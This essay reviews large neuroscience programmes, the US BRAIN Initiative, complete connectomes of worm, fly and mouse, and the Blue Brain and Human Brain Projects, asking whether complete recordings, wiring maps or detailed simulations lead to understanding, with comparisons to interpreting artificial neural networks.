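The budget would rise from $40 million in 2014 to $400 million a year by 2020, and then to $500 million a year until 2025. NIH (2014) put the total at $4.5 billion over 12 years. The working group had not done a detailed costing and called its estimates extremely optimistic. The budget left out the cost of getting new devices for the human brain through regulatory approval, which might be $100 million to $200 million per device.

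The group also explained how to judge the results. In the short run, it wanted NIH to make sure that new tools and data were widely available. For the somewhat longer term, it called the use of tools by people outside the laboratory that built them "the most potent indicator of their value". In the long run, the measure would be scientific and medical advances.

### Objections at the launch

Partha Mitra, a theorist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, agreed that neuroscientists needed to record from more neurons, but in Scientific American's *What’s Wrong with the Brain Activity Map Proposal* he called the goal of recording every action potential incoherent. Neurons respond to the outside world as well as to one another, so the record would make sense only alongside everything the animal had perceived and done, and the next animal would have a different history. Mitra compared a complete activity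 map to a tape recording of every English sentence a person has spoken, which can be played back without any understanding of English. Scientists want the rules that determine what neurons would do under any conditions, and Mitra thought those rules come from the wiring and from the properties of individual cells, which the proposal neglected. He had a stake in this, because his own group was mapping the wiring of the mouse brain.

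Artificial neural networks offer a partial test of the argument. Researchers can record every activation in a language model on any input they like, which is more than the Brain Activity Map promised for brains, and they still struggle to explain how the model works. Jonas and Kording had the same trouble with a complete recording of a microprocessor. These difficulties support Mitra's claim that recording everything isn't enough, but they also count against his alternative, because researchers know every weight in the language model too.

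Bargmann and Newsome's group answered much of this objection by broadening the plan. *The BRAIN Initiative* (Jorgenson, Newsome and colleagues, 2015), the group's published summary, limits complete recordings to "some test cases" and makes cell types and wiring priorities in their own right. Bargmann defended the emphasis on circuits by saying that neuroscientists had studied neurons one at a time for 60 years and imaged the whole brain for 20, but that most cognition happens somewhere in between.

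Mitra had also argued that big science succeeds when it has a clear and feasible engineering goal, such as landing on the moon or sequencing the genome. The working group had no good answer. Jorgenson and colleagues compare the Initiative to the Apollo programme, then concede that they can't foresee where the new technologies will lead. So nobody could say at any point what fraction of the Initiative's work was done, whereas geneticists could say how much of the genome they had sequenced.

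Another critic, a correspondent in Scientific American's *Two more reasons why big brain projects are premature*, wrote that technology should follow the concepts. The psychologist Gary Marcus made a milder version of this complaint in *The Trouble With Brain Science* (2014), a month after the working group reported. He approved of the spending and of tools such as optogenetics, but thought that neither the Initiative nor its European counterpart had addressed what a good theory of the brain would look like.

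The working group could cite its fifth priority, and Jorgenson and colleagues list about 30 questions that the new tools should help to answer, such as how the brain holds something in short-term memory and how circuits make decisions. But together these questions cover most of neuroscience, so they don't help much in deciding which instrument to build first.

Eve Marder, who studies small neural circuits at Brandeis University, worried instead that the rising cost of equipment would leave researchers at less wealthy institutions behind (*The haves and the have nots*, Marder 2013). She later added that intuition about how to analyse data may become more important as the amount of data grows (*Understanding Brains*, Marder 2015). Marder herself belonged to the working group, whose members wanted NIH to make new tools and data available to everyone and expected discoveries to come from small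 teams in hundreds of laboratories.

By 2024 the Initiative had supported lead researchers at 265 institutions (Miller, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *The BRAIN Initiative*). The money was spread widely, but that count doesn't show how evenly NIH divided it. In the interview *From connectomes to projectomes*, the neuroscientist Clay Reid described the first meeting of a large cell-atlas project, with about 200 people. Some were junior scientists without permanent posts, but Reid admitted that the participants were "still the 1%".

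### Three instruments and who paid for them

The best-known new electrode of the decade is the Neuropixels probe, a silicon needle a centimetre long and about as wide as a human hair. The first version, published in 2017, has 960 recording sites, far more than older probes, and researchers can read 384 of them at once. With two probes, they recorded more than 700 neurons in an awake mouse. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Wellcome Trust, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation and the Allen Institute paid for this version, not the BRAIN Initiative. Initiative grants helped pay for the second version, published in 2021, which has 5,120 sites on four prongs and is small enough for long-term recordings in freely moving mice.

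Calcium indicators let researchers watch neurons fire through a microscope. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, and an indicator protein such as GCaMP glows more brightly when it binds calcium. Researchers put the protein's gene into neurons and film the flashes. GCaMP6, the version that made the method popular, could reveal single action potentials in living mice, which earlier versions mostly missed. It came from a Howard Hughes Medical Institute laboratory in 2013, before the Initiative had awarded any grants.

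The Initiative did fund better microscopes for these indicators. In 2014 the working group could point to recordings of hundreds of neurons and hoped for millions. In 2021 Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory at Rockefeller University, with support from the Initiative, imaged about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, each about twice a second. An action potential lasts about a millisecond, so this rate is too slow to show the order in which neurons fire.

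The third product, a census of cell types, clearly came from the Initiative. Mott and colleagues describe a plan, begun in 2017, to spend $250 million on it over five years. Researchers measured which genes were active in each of millions of cells and grouped cells with similar patterns. In 2023 they published an atlas of the whole mouse brain, the first for any mammal, which sorted about four million cells into roughly 5,300 groups. Drafts for humans and other primates used the same approach. Such an atlas is immediately useful because a gene active in only one type of cell can help researchers deliver a light-sensitive channel only to those cells.

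The number of groups depends on how different two cells must be before researchers put them in separate groups. Jorgenson and colleagues had asked how fine the categories need to be for understanding a circuit. Researchers can't answer that from gene activity alone, because the answer depends on what the cells do.

This record makes the Initiative hard to judge as a whole. Instruments improved greatly over the decade, but private foundations built two of the most important ones, which neuroscientists would have had without the Initiative. The foundations' success is still evidence that building tools first can be worthwhile, but it is weaker evidence that a large public programme was necessary.

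### The 2025 evaluation

The most detailed assessment of the spending is *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's impacts in systems and computational neuroscience* (Bader, Bingham and colleagues, *eLife*, 2025). It examines the programmes for neural circuit research, which spent about $1 billion from 2014 to 2023. Small projects received $384 million, large teams $403 million, research on people with electrodes in their brains $100 million, and new theories, models and mathematical methods $65 million.

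Bader and colleagues compared these awards with 127 ordinary NIH grants for projects that researchers proposed themselves. The table shows the median for each type of full-scale grant. The relative citation ratio compares a paper's citations with those of other papers on the same topic from the same year, and 1.0 is typical.

| Type of grant | Papers per grant | Citations per grant | Relative citation ratio per paper | Citations per $1 million |
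|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit research, large teams | 25 | 669 | 2.6 | 195 |
| Circuit research, small projects | 4 | 48 | 1.7 | 14 |
| Research on people | 6 | 73 | 1.9 | 21 |
| Theories, models and methods | 9 | 79 | 1.2 | 23 |
| Ordinary NIH grants | 9 | 191 | 1.1 | 117 |

The large teams did best on every measure shown, but they also had much more money. Their median funding was $2.9 million a year, against $0.6 million for the small circuit projects. The other Initiative grants earned fewer citations than ordinary grants, both per grant and per dollar, but their individual papers did better than ordinary ones when compared with work on the same topic.

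Timing probably explains part of this. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and the ordinary grants go back to 2014, while NIH started the full-scale programmes for small projects and large teams only around 2017. The relative ratio adjusts for a paper's age, so it is the fairer comparison, and the Initiative scores higher on it. But that may be because the Initiative attracted stronger researchers or chose more fashionable projects.

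The first version of a companion paper, *The NIH BRAIN Initiative’s Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023*, did not compare BRAIN grants with other funded grants. An *eLife* reviewer objected that work good enough to win a grant will probably have more impact than the average paper in its field, whoever pays for it. The reviewer guessed that this was not the real explanation for the BRAIN papers' impact but wanted evidence. The journal rated the evidence for impact "incomplete". The NIH staff then combined the two papers and added the 127 ordinary grants for comparison.

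The evaluation provides little evidence on whether investing in instruments was worthwhile. All its authors work for NIH, which ran the programmes. More importantly, they studied the grants for circuit research, and NIH had moved most technology development into separate programmes in 2015. The main exception is the $65 million for theories, models and methods. For software from those grants, Bader and colleagues counted how many users had marked each program as a favourite on the code-sharing site GitHub, and programs for analysing calcium images were among the most popular. This measure is closer than citations to the working group's own test, which was whether a tool was used outside the laboratory that made it. The evaluation has no such figures for probes or microscopes.

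Bader and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers may use a tool that few of them cite. Citations can also overstate how much a paper explains, because scientists cite a paper for its data or method even if it explains nothing.

### Has understanding followed?

One of the team grants in the evaluation supports the International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that train mice on the same task. A mouse sees a faint striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and turns a wheel to bring it to the centre. In 2025 the group published recordings from 139 mice, made by inserting Neuropixels probes 699 times across 279 brain areas. Signals about the pattern appeared first in areas known to handle vision and then spread to a limited set of others, while signals about the coming movement appeared almost everywhere.

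Neuroscientists could hardly have made this discovery with older equipment, because they used to choose a few brain areas in advance and record only there. It shows where the information is but, like a probe on a neural network, doesn't show which areas the mouse needs to make its decision or how those areas produce it.

*Charismatic and Visionary Leaders* similarly says of the Initiative's work as a whole that researchers still don't know how to deal with large numbers of complicated neurons that differ from one another. *In Silico* says anyone planning a brain activity map should ideally start with several competing theories, which is close to what Marcus had wanted.

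Miller and colleagues are more positive and think the programme has succeeded beyond what its founders imagined. Their best examples are medical. Patients can now control prosthetic limbs or produce speech through devices that read their brain activity, and doctors have tailored electrical stimulation to individual patients with severe depression. These benefits are important, but they build on earlier work. By 2006, a paralysed man had already controlled a computer cursor through a device that read his brain activity. Miller and colleagues were also writing to persuade Congress to restore the Initiative's funding.

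The Initiative's own staff make a more modest claim about understanding. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Inventing the Future* (2025) says that scientists are now "beginning to understand the core building blocks of the brain" and lists fundamental principles of brain function among the results to expect within the next ten years. The 2014 plan had already made such principles a goal for the first ten. This is disappointing if one expected understanding to arrive on schedule, but the microscope took much longer than ten years to lead to understanding, and the Initiative's discovery phase was not allowed to run as planned.

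### The cuts and the new road map

The budget peaked at $680 million in 2023, above the $500 million that the working group had requested. Much of the money came from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set a fixed schedule of payments. When the scheduled payment fell in 2024, Congress did not increase the regular budget to compensate, and the Initiative lost $278 million, about 40% of its funding. By 2025 its budget had fallen to $321 million.

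The cuts came in the years when the working group had wanted to use the new tools for discovery. Miller and colleagues report that the cuts hit circuit research especially hard, and that NIH stopped accepting new applications for the small circuit projects. A disappointing second decade would be poor evidence against the original plan, because the government abandoned part of it before anyone could see the results.

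Funding recovered somewhat in 2026. The spending law that President Trump signed on 3 February gave the Initiative about $429 million, a third more than the year before, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill* (2026). But $195 million of that was the last payment under the Cures Act. To fill the gap, 150 organisations have asked Congress for $468 million in regular funding for fiscal year 2027, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*.

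The Initiative's plan for the next decade, published in November 2025, has four priorities: joining up its databases, developing treatments that act on specific circuits, studying the human brain, and combining neuroscience with AI. The first priority is a result of the earlier success with tools. The Initiative's researchers have collected nearly 12 petabytes (12 million gigabytes) of data in nine separate archives with different formats and access rules, so anyone relating a cell's genes to its connections or activity must first make the datasets compatible.

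Outside neuroscientists gave the plan a mixed reception in The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding*. External scientists had led the discussions behind the two earlier reports, while this plan grew out of a survey of about 100 people who work for the Initiative. Anthony Movshon of New York University found it scientifically reasonable but vague about how to reach its goals: "It doesn't give you something to argue with." Joshua Sanes of Harvard, who had served on the 2014 working group, doubted that the United States could meet the goals in ten years under current politics. Marder thought a ten-year plan might be a waste of effort while researchers were struggling to keep their labs open.

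## What complete wiring diagrams explain

Partha Mitra, who criticised the plan to record every neuron's activity, thought that neuroscientists would learn more from the brain's wiring. They now have complete connectomes, which are maps of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them, for a worm and a fly, and partial ones for the mouse. Connectomes are biology's closest precedent for interpretability, because AI researchers know every connection in their networks from the start. They can therefore ask neuroscientists whether a complete map leads to understanding.

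### How to map a brain

Neurons communicate mainly at synapses, tiny contacts where one cell releases a chemical that excites or inhibits the next. The fibres leading to them are too thin for an ordinary light microscope, so researchers use an electron microscope. They either cut the brain into slices about a thousandth as thick as a hair and photograph each one, or scan the top of a solid block, shave off a thin layer and scan again.

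Each picture shows only a small patch of a neuron, and someone has to find the same patch in slice after slice to recover the cell's shape. Because of this, the first map of a worm's nervous system, begun in the 1970s, took a decade. AI now does most of the tracing and also finds the synapses. In 2021, researchers finished eight worm connectomes after two years of work (Jain and Lichtman, 2026, *From Pixels to Minds*). People still have to correct the software where it has joined two neurons or lost a branch.

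This correction took about 33 person-years for the brain of an adult female fruit fly. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports 139,255 neurons with 54.5 million synapses between them. The 21 million images came from Davi Bock's laboratory. According to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), Bock now wants to use the same technology across biology.

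The fly map includes all the neurons but not all their synapses. The software detected about 130 million synapses, but in more than half of them the receiving side lay on a small twig that nobody had attached to a neuron. This matters less for strong connections, because they consist of many synapses. If the map missed each synapse independently at this rate, it would miss all ten synapses of a ten-synapse connection less than 1% of the time. The map also leaves out electrical synapses, where current passes directly between cells, because the images weren't sharp enough to show them.

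### Forty years with the worm's map

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. Sydney Brenner chose it in the 1960s to find out how genes build a nervous system and how that system produces behaviour. He and three colleagues published its wiring in 1986. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* reports that this map still had a major gap among the neurons of the nerve cord. It also says that knowing the wiring is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be enough.

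Biologists used the map at once. A worm speeds up when touched on the tail and backs away when touched on the head. Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the wiring to choose which neurons to kill with a laser, and so found the ones these reactions require.

Biologists could not have found the connections essential to the worm's touch reaction from the map alone. The touch neurons in the tail make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neurons, but only one of those classes is essential to the reaction, and it receives just four of the synapses. For touches to the head, the essential link is 2 synapses out of 58. Early guesses about how signals flow through the worm were therefore mostly wrong. By 2013 biologists had linked more than 60% of the worm's neuron types to some behaviour, but they still didn't know what most of the connections do. The functions of many neurons remain unknown, according to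 *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024).

One reason is that the same wiring can produce different behaviour. A pair of the worm's sensory neurons detects a chemical that other worms release. The neurons' chemical synapses make the worm avoid the chemical, while their electrical synapses can make it join the other worms. Neuromodulators, substances that drift between cells and change how they respond, can strengthen or silence connections without leaving a trace in an electron microscope image.

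The properties of single cells matter too. In one experiment, researchers took two neurons from a crab and used a computer to make each inhibit the other, so they fired in turn. Changing the strength of the artificial synapses or of one electrical current inside the cells greatly altered the rhythm, although the wiring diagram stayed the same.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested the worm's wiring diagram directly. In 113 worms, they used light to activate neurons one at a time and filmed the calcium signals of the others. The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, the second neuron responded to the first in 6% of the pairs. A response was more likely when the two neurons were directly connected, but many directly connected pairs showed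 none.

Because a signal can also take an indirect route, the researchers compared their measurements with a simulation of the whole network. They estimated the strength of each connection from its number of synapses, and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene activity. Guessing the average response for every pair of neurons would have predicted the size of the responses more accurately than the simulation did. Agreement was still poor after they adjusted the strengths and signs to fit their own measurements.

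Part of the explanation is that worm neurons also communicate without synapses. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but many neurons responded when the researchers activated it. These included three types of neurons that the map had predicted would not respond. In mutant worms that can't release certain signalling molecules properly, those three types responded weakly or not at all.

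The worms in this experiment were immobilised, and the added genes made them sluggish even when free. The simulation also relied on assumptions about timing that may be wrong, and chemicals that spread by diffusion may matter less in a larger brain. But the result for RID doesn't depend on the simulation, and it shows that a map of synapses can miss strong and fast effects. Other researchers have begun to check their models against these measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, for example, activates simulated neurons one at a time and compares the results with the real worm's responses.

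### Wiring plus a task

The best evidence that wiring can predict activity comes from the fly. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part of the brain that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Each connection had the strength

± (number of synapses) × (strength of one synapse)

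The number of synapses came from the map, and their sign came from gene activity. The strength of a single synapse was unknown, but the researchers assumed it was the same for all connections between the same two cell types. Each cell type also had an unknown resting voltage and response speed. This left 734 unknown values, compared with more than a million in a model without the map.

To find the unknown numbers, the researchers assumed that the circuit's task is to detect motion. They showed the model film clips and adjusted the numbers, as developers do when training an artificial network, until a simple decoder could compute the motion in the clips from the model's activity. They trained 50 such models without using any recordings from flies, then compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies.

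Some neurons in a fly's visual system respond when the light gets brighter and others when it gets dimmer. Taken together, the models correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types where biologists knew it. They also identified the two families of neurons, T4 and T5, that are the first to respond to the direction of motion.

The researchers then kept the wiring but removed the task, giving the unknown numbers random values. These models still accurately predicted whether neurons prefer brighter or dimmer light, but they were poor at predicting which neurons respond to direction. Models that included the task but specified only which types of cells connect also gave poor predictions. So the wiring was enough to predict the simpler property, light preference, but predicting the more interesting one, response to direction, required both the detailed wiring and the task.

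Even together, the wiring diagram and the task did not determine a single mechanism. One subtype of T4 responds to upward motion in real flies. In some of the 50 models it preferred upward motion, in others downward motion, and in the rest it had no preference. The models in which it preferred upward motion did best at the task, but their average error was only 0.4% lower than that of the models in which it preferred downward motion. A recording from this one cell type would show which models have the right preference and which of two mechanisms its inputs use.

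The researchers knew which task to assume because biologists had already studied motion detection in flies thoroughly. That earlier work established what the circuit was for and made it possible to check the answers. Starting with the problem the circuit solves is close to what Krakauer and colleagues recommend. This study doesn't show how well the method would work on a circuit whose purpose is unknown.

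It may also work less well where neurons have more connections. The researchers tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, as if they knew which neurons were connected but not how strongly. With 10% of the possible connections present, a neuron's predicted and real activity had a typical correlation of 0.85. With 80% present, the correlation fell to 0.38. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised it above 0.9 in every case.

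### Old questions and new ones

The largest map of this kind for a mammal comes from MICrONS, a project on the visual cortex of a single mouse. Researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then removed about a cubic millimetre of its brain and imaged it. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes the resulting map, which contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses.

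Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the map to test two old ideas. Donald Hebb proposed that neurons that are active together connect. According to Peters' rule, neurons connect wherever their fibres happen to meet. The team compared connected neurons with pairs whose fibres came within five thousandths of a millimetre of each other but formed no synapse. Connected neurons responded to the videos more similarly, so proximity can't be the whole explanation. Smaller studies had found this within one area, and the new map showed that it holds across layers and areas.

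The evidence comes from one mouse and only 148 neurons whose outgoing fibres people had corrected by hand, together with 4,811 of their partners. It also depended on the recordings as much as on the map, because the images alone don't show what a neuron responds to. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) has since used the same data to study another old question, how the visual system comes to respond to an object in the same way when its appearance changes. It reports that the wiring reflects a hierarchy in which some neurons tolerate more of this change than others.

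Fly researchers also had a question before they had the map. They had identified two genes that make neurons differ between the sexes, and a group of male neurons that promotes both courtship song and aggression, but they didn't know how these neurons fit into circuits. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) mapped a male's whole central nervous system, which has 166,691 neurons, and compared its brain with existing maps of female brains. The final version appeared in September 2026, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the male map the largest brain map to date.

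Researchers found 262 types of neurons only in the male fruit fly and 69 only in the female, while 7,205 were the same in both. The differences were concentrated in the higher centres of the brain, and the neurons that bring in sensations or move muscles were mostly alike. In many places, the wiring sends the same sensory information into circuits for opposite behaviours. To make such comparisons, researchers have to match neurons between maps, which used to take a lot of manual work. *Uncovering Sex Differences in the Drosophila Ventral Nerve Cord Through Connectome Alignment* (Matsliah, Salmon and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to match them automatically from the pattern of connections. The team has assigned types to about 13,000 neurons in the female's nerve cord.

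These maps have settled, or at least narrowed, questions that were already well defined, but they have seldom led to new ones. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, started from the fly's wiring and made a testable prediction that six little-known cell types help the fly recognise shapes by detecting the orientation of edges. The idea of looking for such neurons, however, came from research on cats around 1960. Mapping a sample of human cortex did reveal something nobody had expected, which was fibres tied in knots. The adult fly map is only two years old, and the history of the worm's map suggests that this is too soon to judge it.

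Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same map if they don't have a sharp question. Some noted that short paths link almost any two neurons in the fly's brain, which could mean that signals spread easily throughout the brain. A simulation in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, based on the same wiring, suggested that activity stays mostly within small, independent groups of neurons. Researchers will have to stimulate real neurons to find out which conclusion is right.

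### Would prediction count as understanding?

Jain and Lichtman accept that wiring isn't enough and that biologists still lack the grand synthesis they wanted for the worm. They blame evolution, which has accumulated so many accidental adjustments that a brain may have no explanation simple enough for a person to grasp. They therefore propose judging understanding by whether researchers can, with the help of AI, simulate a circuit's activity, predict the effects of damaging neurons or connections, and generate artificial connectomes that look like real ones.

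The first of these is already partly possible without a wiring diagram. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an artificial network, trained on recordings from the mouse visual cortex, that can predict how those neurons will respond to unfamiliar kinds of images. MICrONS researchers rely on it as a "digital twin" of their mouse. It is very useful for choosing experiments, but the artificial network would itself need to be explained before it could help explain why a neuron responds as it does.

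Artificial networks strengthen the objection because they pass all three tests easily. Running a network reproduces its activity exactly, deleting a connection shows the effect of the damage, and training again from a different random start produces another network of the same kind. Interpretability researchers still have work to do, so passing these tests can't be the same as understanding the network.

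Jain and Lichtman's second test could still be a good goal for medicine. A doctor deciding where to stimulate a patient's brain needs a reliable prediction more than an explanation. Randi and colleagues' experiment shows that such predictions are still far off, since the worm's wiring poorly predicted what happened when one of its neurons became active.

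## Simulating a brain from its parts

The model of the fly's visual system combined a wiring diagram with a task. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), proposed to assemble a simulated brain from measurements of its parts, without giving it a task, and then study what it did. EPFL and IBM launched his Blue Brain Project in July 2005. In 2013 the Human Brain Project, a larger programme he had founded, won a European award that promised €1 billion. The two projects are the most direct test so far of whether a model built from data, with no particular question in mind, produces understanding.

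### The case for building upward

Markram (2006) wanted to build on earlier models of neurons by simulating circuits, brain regions and finally the whole brain. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley had described two types of ion channel with equations, and together the equations reproduced the action potential. Wilfrid Rall later modelled how signals spread through a neuron's branches, although his colleagues saw no need for that much detail. Markram argued that some properties of the brain appear only once its parts work together, just as nobody can understand molecules by studying atoms alone.

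Markram also objected to simpler models because a researcher who designs a model to do a certain job can usually find several designs that work, without knowing which one the brain uses. A detailed copy would avoid this choice and might do things nobody had thought to look for. Scientists could change any ion channel or type of neuron in it and see what happened, find out why the brain needs so many types, and test treatments. Markram knew the data were incomplete but thought a model would show experimenters what to measure next.

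Markram's best precedent, the work of Hodgkin and Huxley, doesn't quite support building without a question, because they wanted to explain one thing, the action potential. Markram had also compared his project to the Human Genome Project. *Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008) reports that some scientists found this comparison ridiculous. The genome had a known length and an agreed error rate, but nobody has agreed on how much detail a simulated brain needs.

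In *Tools for Analyzing, Repairing, and Simulating the Brain*, Boyden argues that sciences often start to advance rapidly when they reach "ground truth". By this he means a description of a system's parts and their interactions so detailed that further detail adds little, though the phrase usually means a known answer for checking a tool. Once chemists had the periodic table and an account of chemical bonds, they could design complicated new substances. Knowledge of electrons and quantum mechanics allowed physicists to invent computers and LEDs.

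Boyden thinks the best way to find out whether neuroscientists have reached this point is to simulate a brain from their data. If the simulation keeps making correct predictions, the data are good enough. If it works for some stimuli or cells and fails for others, the pattern shows what is missing. He calls this a constructive failure. A simulation could also help researchers choose experiments, because a network of 100,000 neurons has about 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, ways to stimulate five neurons in sequence, far too many to try in an animal.

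The comparison with chemistry may be too hopeful. Chemists have about a hundred elements, whereas Boyden himself counts some 30,000 human genes, whose products can act differently in different parts of the same cell. Studying behaviour also helped to reveal what the building blocks of chemistry were. Mendeleev arrived at the periodic table by comparing how elements behave, nearly thirty years before physicists discovered the electron.

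### Building a piece of rat cortex

Ten years into the Blue Brain project, *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) presented a first-draft digital reconstruction of about 0.3 cubic millimetres of a two-week-old rat's cortex, from an area that handles touch on the hind limb. The reconstruction had about 31,000 neurons.

The team began with the cells. It had recorded from and stained more than 14,000 neurons in brain slices, but only 2,052 had stained well enough to classify. Experts sorted these into 55 types by shape. The team traced 1,009 neurons in three dimensions, repaired the branches that slicing had cut off, and made more neurons by copying these with slightly different branch angles and lengths.

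Next, the team needed to know how many neurons to include in the simulation. Published densities ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre, and even the highest was too low to account for the number of synapses. They counted again and found about 109,000. This is an example of what Boyden calls a constructive failure, because trying to combine the data exposed an error in them.

Nobody had mapped the connections, so the researchers inferred them. Their software positioned the neurons and found about 640 million points where one neuron's outgoing fibre passed close to another's receiving branches. Real neurons form synapses at only a few such points, so the software deleted some at random. It then deleted all the points between pairs of neurons that met at too few, since connected neurons usually share several synapses. Finally, it deleted more connections at random until the spacing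 of synapses along the fibres was realistic. About 37 million synapses remained, or one in 17 of the original points.

To give the simulated neurons electrical behaviour, the team recorded how more than 3,900 real neurons responded to injected current and sorted the responses into 11 patterns. Combining these patterns with the neurons' shapes gave 207 types. For each type, an algorithm adjusted the densities of up to 13 kinds of ion channel until a model neuron responded like the recorded ones. The team then tested the models on stimuli they had not used for fitting and kept about 40% of them.

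The synapses required the most guesswork. The model had 1,941 possible combinations of sending and receiving cell shapes, and experimenters had measured the strength of only a few. When the team used those measurements in the model, the simulated responses were too weak. The team concluded that the experiments had underestimated the strengths, as other recent studies also suggested, and raised them about threefold for excitatory synapses and twofold for inhibitory ones. They gave every combination without data the average for its broad class. When they checked these averages against ten combinations they hadn't used, the correlation was 0.6, so the averages captured only about a third of the variation.

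### What the model reproduced

The finished model produced slow bursts of activity, about one a second, like those in real slices of cortex. Such slices usually sit in fluid with about twice as much calcium as the living brain. When the researchers lowered the calcium in the simulation, the bursts gave way to irregular firing. They then lowered it in real slices and saw the change the model had predicted.

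They also compared the model with experiments on living animals, without adjusting it to fit the results. When they simulated the movement of a whisker, the inhibitory neurons generally responded first, as in real rats, but fewer neurons reduced their firing than in the animals. Some simulated neurons fired in step with the population while others fired independently, as experimenters had also reported.

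The results still depended heavily on the calcium level. The researchers ran these tests close to the threshold where the bursts disappear. At a lower calcium level, within the range reported for awake animals, one of the effects vanished: precisely timed firing patterns in groups of three neurons. Markram and colleagues take this as a sign that the living cortex operates near that threshold. It could also mean that the model matches the animals only when someone chooses the right calcium level.

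The model also left out learning at the synapses, glia (the brain's other main type of cell) and neuromodulators. The team estimated that about 80% of the synapses in this piece of cortex belong to fibres from elsewhere. The simulation replaced most of that input with a steady current.

### Matching without explaining

Critics often object that models like this have so many adjustable numbers that they could match almost anything. The objection is only partly fair here, because Markram's team set the numbers from measurements of cells and synapses, then compared the network with results they had not used to build it. That is a much harder test than fitting a curve to data. But the team described many of the matches only as comparable or reasonable. Quite different models might have matched the results equally well, and this kind of agreement can't show that the inferred details are right.

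Frégnac, who took part in the early phase of the Human Brain Project, raises the worry more sharply in *Flagship Afterthoughts* (2023). He complains that the project's strategy mixed real data with data predicted from them, and then with data "predicted from predicted data". Anyone who studies the result may be learning about the model instead of the brain. For example, the rules for placing connections did not depend on what each neuron responds to, but the later map of mouse visual cortex showed that neurons with similar responses connect more often than neighbours with dissimilar responses. If the same is true of the rat, the model would lack this pattern, and no experiment inside the model could reveal the mistake.

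In *Charismatic and Visionary Leaders*, Eve Marder objects that Markram respected biological variety and then averaged it away. Averaging neurons that work can produce one that doesn't. Suppose a neuron works only if the strengths of two of its currents multiply to 4. One animal's neuron might have strengths of 1 and 4, and another's 4 and 1. Both work, but their average has strengths of 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply to 6.25, so it doesn't work. The 2015 model kept some variety, including separate versions based on the layer thickness and cell density of five rats, but it gave many neurons the same mixture of ion channels. Marder concedes that in 2012 nobody had a simple solution.

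Even a simulation that matched the brain perfectly might not explain much. Neuroscientists had long wondered why neurons in the cortex often fire independently of one another. In 2010 Alfonso Renart and colleagues used a much simpler model to show that neurons can share a lot of excitation and still fire independently, because inhibition cancels the shared excitation. The Blue Brain model produced the same cancellation, which is useful evidence that the explanation holds in more realistic conditions. But the explanation came from the simpler model, and without it the Blue Brain researchers would have had little reason to look for the effect among 31,000 simulated neurons.

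### The Human Brain Project

In 2011 the European Commission held a contest for "flagships", ten-year research programmes with budgets of about €100 million a year. Markram's proposal to build a digital brain was one of two winners out of six, along with a project on graphene. Markram said his project could simulate a human brain at the level of its cells within a decade. According to Frégnac, most participants never believed this.

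The Human Brain Project was broader than Blue Brain. Alain Destexhe, a member of the project, recalls in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain* that it also included a group of laboratories with a different approach. These laboratories looked for principles in experimental data, turned those principles into equations and built computer circuits that used them.

In 2014, early in the project, Markram and the other two members of the executive committee cut most of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, more than 150 scientists signed an open letter to the European Commission saying that the project was badly run and had partly lost its scientific direction. Markram attributed the dispute to some neuroscientists who "were not ready to be united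 under a single vision".

An independent committee recommended clearer scientific goals and the return of cognitive neuroscience. In February 2015 the project's board replaced the three-person executive with a larger group, and the mediation report came out in March. Leadership later moved from Lausanne to the Jülich research centre in Germany. The project worked less on molecules and cells, and more on brain imaging, simplified models of whole regions, and computing services for other researchers. It had cost €607 million when it ended in September 2023. Scientific American reports that €406 million of this came from the EU, while the expert panel that later assessed the project for the Commission says the EU provided the whole amount.

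### What it left behind

The Human Brain Project's largest product is EBRAINS, an online collection of data, models and software linked to supercomputers. When the project ended, EBRAINS had more than 1,000 datasets, 160 tools, and 8,475 returning users from 1,491 institutions, according to the panel's report, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024). EBRAINS also hosts a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 regions of the human brain, which the panel considers one of the most complete available. Researchers used the atlas to identify six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex.

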